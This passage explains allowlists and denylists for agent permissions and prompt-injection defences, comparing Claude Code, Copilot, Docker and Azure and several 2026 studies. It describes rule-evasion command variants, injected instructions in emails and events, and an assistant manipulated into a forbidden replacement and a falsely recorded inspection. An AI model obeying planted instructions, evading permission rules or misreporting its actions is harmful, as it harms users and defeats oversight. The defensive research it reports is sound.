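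The office can also use the answers to narrow an entry without removing it. Windows application control can put PowerShell into a restricted mode that limits what its scripts can do. The office could let the updater install only files signed by named suppliers, and could allow the outside script to run only if its hash matches the approved version. Each of these restrictions may block legitimate work, and a firm that needs PowerShell's full abilities may have to leave it unrestricted for a few administrators and block it for everyone else.

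CSP and most application-control products have a trial mode, which records what the list would block but lets it run. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend such a trial before enforcement. It has to be long enough to catch unusual but legitimate work. A month's trial in spring, for example, would miss a forgotten program that the accounts department needs to close the books in December. If the office approves everything that ran during the trial, it will also approve any malware that was already on its computers. For the same reason, Sedgewick and colleagues advise building the first list from a freshly installed computer that nobody has used.

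## How are allowlists and denylists used for AI tools and actions?

A programming agent raises the same problem as an office computer with PowerShell on its allowlist. The agent needs a shell, the program that runs typed commands, to test its work, but unrestricted access to the shell would let it do nearly anything. The makers of these agents therefore combine an allowlist with a denylist, and usually have a person decide on anything that is on neither list.

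### One command, from request to result

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the model then tries to run `git push`, which sends the new code to a shared server. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule that names the whole shell would prevent this request, because Claude Code hides the shell from the model. A narrower rule, such as one against `git push`, leaves the shell visible and blocks only matching calls.

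Claude Code checks each command against its deny list, then its ask list, then its allow list, and applies the first rule that matches. It therefore prompts the user when a command matches an ask rule, even if a more specific allow rule also matches.

If no rule matches, Claude Code still runs commands that only read, such as listing a folder. A push makes changes, so the outcome depends on the session's mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model called a classifier decides. It normally allows pushes to the project the agent is working on but blocks force pushes, which can overwrite other people's work. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

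The user could also tell the agent not to push. The classifier treats this instruction as a reason to block a push, but Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. When a session gets long, the software shortens the conversation and can remove the message that stated the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

### Four products and their defaults

Other agents use similar lists but process them differently. GitHub's Copilot CLI is a command-line programming agent. Docker's agent software runs agents that users define in a settings file, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent manages services in the company's cloud. The table draws on each company's documentation, including GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, Docker's *Permissions* and Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*.

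| | Order of rules | If no rule matches | If nobody is there to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, ask, allow | Runs read-only actions; a person or a classifier decides the rest | Refuses by default |
| Copilot CLI | Deny, allow | Runs read-only actions and asks about risky ones | Refuses |
| Docker's agent | Deny, allow, ask | By default, runs read-only tools and asks about the rest | Refuses in "restricted" mode |
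| Azure SRE Agent | Deny, allow, ask | Runs the call unless the tool itself requires approval | Approves in "Autonomous" mode |

All four apply deny rules first, but they differ on whether ask rules override allow rules. If a team allows every `git` command and adds a rule to ask before `git push`, Claude Code will ask. Docker's agent will push without asking, because it applies the allow rule first. Microsoft uses the same order as Docker so that an engineer who has already checked a tool can skip further prompts in that conversation. But any user can add such an exception, so an administrator who wants to keep a tool off limits has to deny it.

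When no one answers a permission request, an ask rule can work as a denial in one product and as an approval in another. Inventive HQ explains that when Copilot runs unattended, the call fails with a message that it could not request permission. In Autonomous mode, Azure's agent approves the call itself, even if an administrator put that tool on the ask list.

Deny rules override allow rules, so nobody can build an allowlist by denying every tool and then allowing a few. Default deny requires a separate setting, such as Claude Code's dontAsk mode or Docker's restricted mode, though both still run actions classified as safe. Copilot has an option that hides every tool except those the developer names. An Azure administrator can approximate default deny with a rule that requires approval for every tool, since allow rules override it, but this fails in Autonomous mode.

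A deny rule can sometimes be overridden. Administrators of Azure's agent can write a hook, which is a script or model prompt that checks each tool call, and a hook's approval overrides every other rule. Microsoft's software logs each override. Claude Code's hooks can't override a deny rule, but an add-on called a mod can for some users whose settings aren't managed by an organisation.

### What can a rule restrict?

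A rule can apply to a whole tool, to the arguments of a call, to the files and websites a command can reach, or to the server that supplies the tool. Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent's software to list a server's tools and call them.

| Level | Example of a rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Deny the tool that reads web pages | The shell can download the same page |
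| Arguments | Deny commands that begin with `git push` | `git -C . push` does the same thing |
| Files and network | Let commands reach only github.com | An attacker's project on github.com |
| Server | Allow every tool from the mail server | A tool that deletes all the mail |

People can easily approve more than they meant to when a prompt shows one action but the resulting rule covers others too. If Copilot asks to run `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file, the user can approve `rm` for the rest of the session. GitHub warns that Copilot can then run any `rm` command, including one that deletes everything in the folder.

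Rules about tool arguments may be of little use for an agent that operates a web browser, because its tools only click and type, and the same click can open a page or send a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes a project called ceLLMate that instead applies rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, which show more clearly what the click does.

The right entry can also change from one request to the next. In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project and then to summarise it. The first request needs permission to write in one comment box, while the second only needs permission to read. A fixed list that covers both requests allows more than either one needs. The software could reset the agent and write a new list for each request, but the agent would lose what it had learned from the previous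 request.

A list also can't easily control what an agent does with information after reading it. An agent that publishes software may need a secret key to log in to the publishing service. The allowlist can let it read the key, but the user wants it to use the key only for that service. Enforcing that limit would require tracking the key through the model. So far, researchers can only assume that anything the model has read may have influenced everything it writes, so they soon have to treat all of its output as secret.

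Claude Code reduces some matching errors by reading allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. If a command chains several others, an allow rule has to cover each part that needs approval, but a deny rule only has to match one part. For a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), an allow rule has to match both the link and its target, while a deny rule can match either. As a result, a slightly wrong rule is more likely to block something it should allow than to allow something it should block.

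### Matching a command and limiting its effects

A developer who wants the agent to download files only from GitHub might write a rule allowing commands that begin with `curl http://github.com/` (curl is a common download program). The rule doesn't match a command that uses `https`, puts an option before the address, or stores the address in a variable first. As with file hashes, a missed match is safer on an allowlist, where it usually causes only an unnecessary prompt, than on a denylist, where it can let a forbidden command run.

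An allow rule can also match a command that does far more than the developer intended. For example, `devbox run` starts other programs in a prepared environment, so a rule that allows anything after those two words also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the whole folder. Copilot searches a command's text for file paths and web addresses, but GitHub warns that it can miss an address that the command reads from a file or assembles from pieces.

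Both Anthropic and Docker warn that their rules for commands are not a security boundary. These rules are still useful against accidents, because an agent that isn't trying to evade them will usually write a command in the ordinary way.

A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs, so its limits don't depend on how the agent wrote the command. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system applies the limits to each shell command and any program the command starts. If the agent runs a Python script that tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the change fails, even though the command named only the script.

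The sandbox has its own lists. By default, commands can write only in the project folder and can't reach any website until someone approves it. But they can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold login keys, unless someone adds those files to a denylist. The looser default for reading makes some sense, because a command that reads a key can do less harm if it can't send the key anywhere.

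Each website added to the allowlist weakens that protection. For example, approving github.com may let a program upload a stolen file there. The sandbox also relies on the site name the program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The agent may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a person again has to decide whether to allow it. Administrators can prevent commands from running outside the sandbox in either case.

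The UT Austin lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a setting for each. By default, Codex can write in its workspace, but its commands can't access the network, and it must ask for approval for some other actions.

The lecturer uses much looser settings for Claude Code and warns others not to copy them. These settings allow every shell command except about twenty disastrous ones, such as wiping a disk. The lecturer relies on storing copies of important work elsewhere and reviewing the agent's changes. A denylist is easier to justify when most mistakes are reversible, but a backup doesn't help if the agent sends a secret to a stranger.

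### A closed list for tool servers

An agent's software typically offers the model every tool that an MCP server lists, so the server's owner can in effect add tools to the agent's allowlist. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes separate checks on the server and on each of its tools.

Before using a server, the agent's software looks for a short signed document that identifies the server and states what level of sensitive data the server may handle. The software accepts the document only if it already trusts the signing key and the key's owner is allowed to vouch for that level. The document can also list the addresses where it is valid, so that another server can't reuse it.

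Even for an accepted server, the operator lists the permitted tools, and the software refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network. In Metere's example, an agent that works with Gmail may list labels, search messages and create drafts. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in an email to call "delete_everything", the call fails even if the server offers a tool of that name. The software also records its decisions in a tamper-evident log.

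To test this, Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 disguised tool names, with tricks such as extra spaces and look-alike letters. The gate refused all of them. A gate that accepts only exact names should do this, but the result suggests that the program works as designed. Another set of adversarial tests was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to a server's address.

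Metere's company, Enclawed, already ships the software, but the proposal needs wide adoption to be of much use. Google doesn't publish the signed document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed relies on the signature on its own connector. The stricter version of the software refuses servers that fail the check, while the open version warns the operator but can still allow the connection.

The closed list doesn't prevent misuse of the tools on it. A hidden instruction could still make the agent search for a private message and copy it into a draft, which the user might then send. Metere leaves this to other safeguards that inspect outgoing data and limit what tools can do.

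### When people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code at first asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic later reported in its engineering account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At 93%, users refuse about one request in 14, compared with about one in 33 at the newer figure of 97%. The higher approval rate doesn't show that people had become less careful, because the agent may have been making better requests by then.

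Frequent prompts also give users a reason to change the list. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands; 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code the agent writes. In all, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

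A system that asks for approval by default can therefore end up allowing actions by default, without anyone deciding that it should. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) warned that people tend to reject or disable burdensome security measures, and that hand-written access lists soon become inadequate as an agent's plans change.

Auto mode is meant to reverse this drift. When a user turns it on, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, including those for interpreters, and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Claude Code still allows file reading and most edits inside the project without review. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, still apply.

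The classifier relies partly on a denylist, written in ordinary language, of more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs. It is supposed to judge what a command would do, so rewording a command should be less likely to get past it than past a rule that matches text. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

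The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. This makes it harder for persuasive explanations or planted instructions to get an action approved. But the classifier can still be wrong about what the user agreed to, and Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which AI applications may staff use?

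Employers also use lists to decide which AI applications their staff may use. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools from company devices after engineers had put internal source code into ChatGPT. In February 2025 Australia issued a narrower ban, which barred the products of one Chinese company, DeepSeek, from government devices. A ban on one company's products leaves staff free to use other companies' chatbots unless another rule covers them.

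The US House of Representatives used an allowlist in June 2023, when it authorised only the paid version of ChatGPT and restricted how staff could use it. In March 2024 it told staff not to use Microsoft's Copilot because House data might leak to unapproved cloud services. Eighteen months later, it announced that it would give staff a version of Copilot with stronger data protection. The delay gave the House time to get better terms, but it kept staff from using the product.

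Staff can get around either kind of list by using a personal phone or account. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including putting sensitive information into public tools. The figure does not directly measure the use of unapproved applications, because people can also break policy with approved ones, and some may not admit to breaking it.

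Once an organisation approves an agent, it also has to decide which of the agent's settings staff may change. According to guidance the University of Vermont updated in August 2026, staff can't override a central deny rule in Claude Code. But they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read, because the software merges everyone's entries and an allow entry overrides a deny entry. Anthropic offers a setting that applies only the administrator's read exceptions. It has no such setting for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so developers can always add to that list.

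Official security advice favours limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection, and advised them to use non-AI safeguards to restrict what a system can do. NIST SP 800-53, an older US government catalogue of security controls, calls for least privilege, control over information flow, and logging of access decisions. Metere argues that an agent can't meet these requirements if its software has no record of which servers and tools it may use.

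Companies that make agents give similar advice. OpenAI tells users to enable only the connections that the current task needs. GitHub strongly recommends using Copilot's allow-all options only in an isolated environment, and tells users never to make them the default for every session.

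## What do tests on AI agents show about the two kinds of list?

Most tests of agent security compare a new safeguard with no safeguard, so they don't show whether an allowlist or a denylist works better. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *Persona Guardrail*, published by Uber. They wrote both kinds of list for the same four agents and ran them on the same messages.

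### Uber's comparison

The agents are an office assistant, a banking assistant, a travel assistant and an assistant for the messaging service Slack. The Uber team took these roles from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. The team then put together 2,180 labelled messages from users and agents. Of these, 1,004 are legitimate, 500 are attacks and 496 are out of scope, such as a request to the banking assistant to book a hotel. The other 180 combine a legitimate request with one the agent should refuse.

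Each list describes kinds of request in ordinary language, and a fast language model decides whether a message fits. Both lists therefore match on meaning. The team tried five configurations: a short description of the agent with no list, an allowlist, the same allowlist after a round of corrections, a denylist, and both lists together. These are the results for the 2,000 messages that don't mix good and bad requests:

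| | Accuracy | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope requests blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Denylist | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The refined allowlist beat the denylist in every column. The last column is the surprising one, because default deny usually costs more false blocks.

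Using both lists stopped 27 more bad messages than the refined allowlist alone, but blocked 46 more good ones. Pal and colleagues conclude that the denylist adds nothing useful. That depends on how much harm a missed attack does. Eleven of the 27 were attacks, and a bank might accept four extra false blocks for each attack it stops. But half of the test messages were bad, and far fewer would be in real traffic, so there would be more false blocks for each attack stopped. Uber's production design still includes a denylist of known attacks shared by all its agents.

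### How much of the gap comes from attacks?

Most of the denylist's errors were out-of-scope requests that it let through. It let through 488 bad messages, about 424 of them out-of-scope requests and 64 of them attacks. The refined allowlist let through 32 out-of-scope requests and 15 attacks. Without the out-of-scope requests, the denylist's accuracy would be 90.0% and the allowlist's 96.6%, so the gap would shrink from almost 25 points to less than seven.

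A customer who asks a bank's assistant to book a hotel isn't evading anything. The bank may still have good reason to block the booking, since the assistant could promise something the bank can't deliver. The denylist was also bound to do badly here, because nobody can list every request that falls outside a banking assistant's job.

The labels also favour the allowlist. The team based every label on the same allowlist that the guard then used, so the test can't reveal an entry that permits something it shouldn't. The denylist had to match labels that came from a different document. When the team tested the refined allowlist on messages that hadn't guided the corrections, it was still 96.0% accurate. The corrections therefore probably didn't just fit particular examples, but the labels still came from the allowlist.

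The attacks were also fairly uniform. The team generated most of them from templates, filling in different names, addresses and sums of money, partly because the language model refused to write attacks. The guard checked messages in isolation and no agent ran in the test, so nobody knows which of the attacks that passed would have led an agent to do harm.

No attacker adapted to the lists in this comparison. In a separate experiment, the team had several language models try to get past its guard. Some attackers could read the full list of permitted requests, and all could try again after a failure. The guard blocked more than 85% of attacks in the worst case and more than 90% in the others. These figures may overstate how well the guard works, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks. The team reports no such experiment with the denylist alone,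 so the results don't show which list loses more of its effectiveness when the attacker can read it.

### A new list for each task

Uber's test also left out prompt injection through material the agent reads. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested a defence against this attack that writes a new allowlist for every task. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the catalogue of tools, and lists the tools the task should need. The model hasn't yet seen any emails or web pages, so an instruction hidden in one can't add a tool to the list. The lists averaged about four tools, from catalogues of 11 to 28.

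In one task, the user asks who is coming to a networking event. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent obeyed it. The allowlist for that task includes only calendar and contact lookups, so it would block the email.

Shavit also tested two additions. One limits the details of a call, for example to a recipient whom the user named. The full audit adds a required order of steps and a few smaller checks. The table gives results for 76 AgentDojo tasks that Shavit had not used to design the system:

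| | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks with a flagged call | Legitimate tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist with argument limits | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The plain allowlist provides most of the protection. Going from argument limits to the full audit stops another 2.2% of attacks but nearly doubles the share of legitimate tasks that have a call blocked.

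The system can send a flagged call for review instead of blocking it. The attack figures count every flag as a success for the defence, which is correct only if the reviewer refuses the call. A person who approves nearly every prompt would rarely do that. Shavit tried a language model as the reviewer instead, without showing it anything the agent had read. In the cheapest configuration, the model approved seven of 28 flagged legitimate calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

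That configuration keeps the argument limits but lets the agent read the user's own mail, files and calendar without a check. With it, only 8.8% of legitimate tasks had a blocked call, and the share of attacks that reached a harmful step stayed at 4.3%. An attacker who makes an agent search a mailbox gains little until the agent sends something out. Opening a web page still needs a check, because the agent can leak data in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted that tool from the full audit as well, the share of attacks that reached a harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

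### What an old log can't show

Shavit's figures for these defences all come from logs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, working through the tasks with no defence in place. Shavit didn't run any of the defences with a live agent. A program found the first harmful call in each log and counted the attack as defeated if the defence would have flagged that call.

A live agent would have received a refusal at that point and carried on, perhaps by putting the same text into an invitation, like the calendar agent that can't send email. The log can't show this because everything recorded after the harmful call follows from that call having succeeded. Replay therefore tends to make a defence look safer than it is. It can also exaggerate how much legitimate work the defence prevents, since a live agent might finish a task some other way after one blocked call.

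AgentDojo includes a tool filter, which uses a language model to pick the relevant tools before the agent begins. Shavit rescored AgentDojo's published runs on the same 76 tasks. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 67.1% for an undefended agent. A detector that looks for planted instructions, which works more like a denylist, let through 7.9% of attacks but cut completed tasks to 42.1%. This is fairly good evidence for short, task-specific allowlists, but it comes from one detector and one older agent, and the attacker used the same fixed wording throughout.

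In Shavit's live pilot with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs even without a defence, so there was nothing for a defence to improve. This doesn't show that the agent is safe, because an attack that works one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, and a determined attacker would try different wording.

### Harm through permitted tools

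An attacker who knows the allowlist will look for something harmful to do with the tools on it. *Sapien* (2026) examined 212 attacks aimed at tools that the user's task requires. A tool allowlist blocked 32.4% of them, and rules that also depended on what had happened earlier in the session blocked 64.6%. Both figures are calculations that assume an attacker fully controls the agent and can make any sequence of calls the rules permit, which is harsher than most live attacks.

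In Shavit's logs, by comparison, the allowlist stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The two studies differ in many ways, but the choice of target probably explains much of the gap. Many of the attacks in the logs needed a tool that the user's task didn't. An attacker adapting to an allowlist would avoid those attacks, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how well an allowlist works against such an attacker.

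A list of tool names can fail completely if the harm lies in the details of a call. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test with 687 violations of company rules, such as a transfer above a spending limit. All of the violations use permitted tools, so an allowlist of tools would stop none of them. The team designed the test that way, so it doesn't show how common such violations are in practice.

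Checking the details of each call helps, but it leaves smaller gaps. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into checks on each call and ran two live agents behind them. Without the checks, 46.5% of banking attacks succeeded against one agent and 44.1% against the other. With them, none of the malicious calls that the benchmark counts went through. A list of known payees blocks payments to strangers, but planted instructions could still redirect a payment to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark didn't count that as a successful attack.

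*One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined denylists for coding agents and found that most left open another way to cause the effect they were meant to block.

### Customers who keep arguing

An attacker can also be the customer. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as customer-service assistants for a simulated shop. The assistants had 33 tools and a written policy. Another language model played a customer who wanted something the policy forbade, such as a refund sent to an unapproved address. The customer couldn't see the policy, but it had a plausible story, adapted its arguments to the assistant's replies, and kept going after a refusal.

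The adaptive customer made the assistants fail in 39.3% of conversations on average, compared with 20% to 25% for four simpler attacks on the same tasks. The failure rate rose to 56.3% when the customer first asked for help with an unrelated, legitimate matter. Sending the policy again to two of the assistants before the attack made no difference, so they had not simply forgotten it during the longer conversation.

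The 39.3% failure rate includes conversations in which the assistant refused the forbidden request but then didn't complete a legitimate one. These account for 22.0 points. The assistants took a forbidden or otherwise unauthorised action in 17.3% of conversations. The comparison with simpler attacks uses the combined rate, so it doesn't show how many more forbidden actions the adaptive customer obtained.

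Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested two guards that check an action before the assistant carries it out. One is a set of fixed checks in code that compare the action with the shop's records. The other is a language model that reads the policy and the whole conversation.

| | No guard | Coded checks | Language-model guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
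| Legitimate conversations with at least one block | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Legitimate conversations where the guard never approved an authorised action | – | 0% | 8.1% |

The coded checks halved the harmful actions, and in legitimate conversations they blocked only actions the customer wasn't entitled to. The language-model guard stopped slightly more harm but never approved 147 authorised actions. These occurred in 101 legitimate conversations, 100 of which failed. The guard first blocked another 175 authorised actions, then approved them once the assistant had completed a required step, such as asking the customer to confirm.

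Neither guard is a plain list, and a plain list of tools wouldn't have worked. The shop's policy lets an assistant reissue a gift card to one customer, whose account shows an approval, and forbids it for another. An allowlist either includes the reissue tool or omits it, so it would allow both reissues or block both.

### Blocking work that someone has approved

A short allowlist often leaves out rare, consequential actions, which are sometimes the ones people most need. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. Attacks succeeded against three undefended models between 59% and 96% of the time, and a fixed allowlist reduced this to 5% for each model. But the allowlist also refused all 30 high-impact changes that the operators had properly approved. A gate that checked for approval let all 30 through and refused calls that didn't match what the operators had approved.

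Denylists cause false blocks too, especially if they match on something larger than the banned item. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes seven weeks of ordinary research with a coding agent that was barred from certain files. The rules produced 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had combined several commands into one request, and a rule against one command blocked them all. This is one project with one set of rules, so the proportion could easily differ elsewhere.

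### What a refusal gives away

Every refusal also gives information to whoever receives it. In one of the shop conversations, a customer reported a small tear in a $1,899 sofa. The assistant explained that a technician would have to inspect it before the shop could send a replacement. The customer learned from this what to pretend, and agreed to a replacement as though the inspection had already happened. The assistant shipped one and recorded an inspection result that no technician had given.

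Explaining the rule clearly doesn't always help the attacker. In another conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 explained the rule to a customer who tried eight arguments over fifteen messages. The model rejected them all and then completed the return correctly.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that an agent refused access to a record can infer, even without an explanation, that the record exists and that someone wants to protect it. An agent steered by an attacker might pass this on in a later message. A filter that looks for stolen text would miss the leak, because the agent never read the record. Chinaei proposes treating the agent's next action after a refusal with more suspicion, which will sometimes delay a harmless action.

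A refusal reveals more under a denylist than under an allowlist. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible actions, an allowlist of 50 refuses 950, so a refusal reveals very little about any particular action. A denylist of 19 refuses only those 19, so each refusal reveals an action that the list's author thought dangerous. Permission reveals more under an allowlist, because an attacker who gets an action past it has found one of only 50 entries.

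Developers could hide the reasons for refusals, or give the same reply whether a file is protected or doesn't exist. But an honest agent needs to know why a call failed, or it may waste time repeating one that can never succeed. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents under strict rules were refused at least once in about a third of trials, and some kept trying. A reasonable compromise might be to give the agent a brief reason and keep the full details in a log that only the administrator can read.

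### Guards that learn from new attacks

Shang and colleagues tested a guard that trains on new attacks, using a language model that reads the policy and judges each proposed call. In each of ten rounds, a second model wrote new requests, some meant to break the rules and some legitimate. An agent turned the requests into calls, and the guard trained on equal numbers of violating and permitted calls.

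In tests on separate cases, the share of attacks that got through fell from 19.6% to 8.2%, while the share of legitimate cases with a blocked call rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. In unfamiliar kinds of scenarios, successful attacks fell from 17.1% to 7.9%, and false blocks rose from 2.0% to 5.9%. This trade-off is good if half of all requests are attacks, as in the test, but much worse if attacks are rare.

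The team also tested whether it helps to keep inventing new attack methods. It trained one guard against a fixed collection of attack strategies and another against a collection that grew from 18 to 25. The first guard let through 10.8% of attacks and blocked 6.7% of legitimate cases, while the second let through 8.2% and blocked 7.5%. The second guard did better mainly because it blocked attacks that the first had only marked as needing verification, which made up 13 of the 15 attacks that only the second blocked. If such a mark counts as a block, the advantage disappears.

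The final test used the same attacks on both guards, so nobody looked for the trained guard's remaining weaknesses. The test measures how well a guard learned from past attacks, which isn't quite the same as how well it would resist an attacker who studies it. The gains may also depend on the setting. In a small trial with simulated tools from another source, training cut successful attacks from 20.0% to 2.2%, but false blocks rose by about 13 percentage points.

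An organisation can update an allowlist without training a model. Uber's team revised the wording of its entries twice and tested each version on messages it hadn't used for the revision. False passes fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%, while false blocks fell from 4.8% to 2.7% and then rose to 3.9%. People can read the revised entries, which makes them easier to check than a retrained model. However, the labels in these tests came from the allowlist, which is also a weakness of Uber's main comparison.

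### How to run a fair comparison

A better experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same written policy, tools, number of hours and unit of matching, then have one team write an allowlist and the other a denylist. If one list matched names and the other matched meaning, the effect of that difference could be mistaken for a difference between allowlists and denylists. People who had seen neither list would judge which outcomes were harmful by what happened to the accounts and files. Judging outcomes this way would have caught the redirected payments in the banking test.

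Tests should compare the lists at equal rates of false blocks. In Shang and colleagues' test, one guard let through 32.5% of attacks and blocked 2.8% of legitimate cases, while another let through 15.0% and blocked 28.4%. Those figures don't show which guard is better at telling attacks from legitimate cases, because the second may simply block more of both. A list has no adjustable threshold, so each team would have to write several versions, from strict to permissive. The organisers could then compare the versions that block, say, 2% of legitimate tasks.

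The agents should be live, so that they can look for another route after a refusal. They must also be vulnerable enough that some attacks succeed without a list, or the experiment will end like the GPT-5.2 pilot. If the newest agents resist every attack the organisers can devise, a second version could let the attackers choose the agent's calls directly. This would show what each list permits in the worst case, though not how often an agent would reach that worst case.

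The attackers should have a copy of the list and be free to try again. Single attempts can give a very misleading picture. In Uber's test, 3.0% of attacks passed the refined allowlist and 12.8% passed the denylist. If every attempt had those chances independently of the others, this is how often an attacker would eventually get through:

| Attempts | Refined allowlist | Denylist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
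| 10 | 26% | 75% |
| 50 | 78% | 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than if they were, and one who repeats the same trick could do worse. The experiment should therefore report success after different numbers of attempts, and some trials should lock attackers out after a few refusals.

A test comparing the two kinds of list would also need many varied attacks. Reliably telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one takes about 430 independent attacks on each list, and variations on one story don't count as independent. The shop test used 153 attacks based on 17 stories. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues accounted for this overlap, the uncertainty around a single assistant's failure rate grew from about 8 percentage points either way to about 18.

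Finally, the experiment should last long enough for the tools and lists to change. Halfway through, the organisers could add new tools, some useful and some dangerous, because default deny and default allow should differ most in how they handle new tools. Both teams could then update their lists in response to attacks and user complaints, and the organisers could record how long the updates took.
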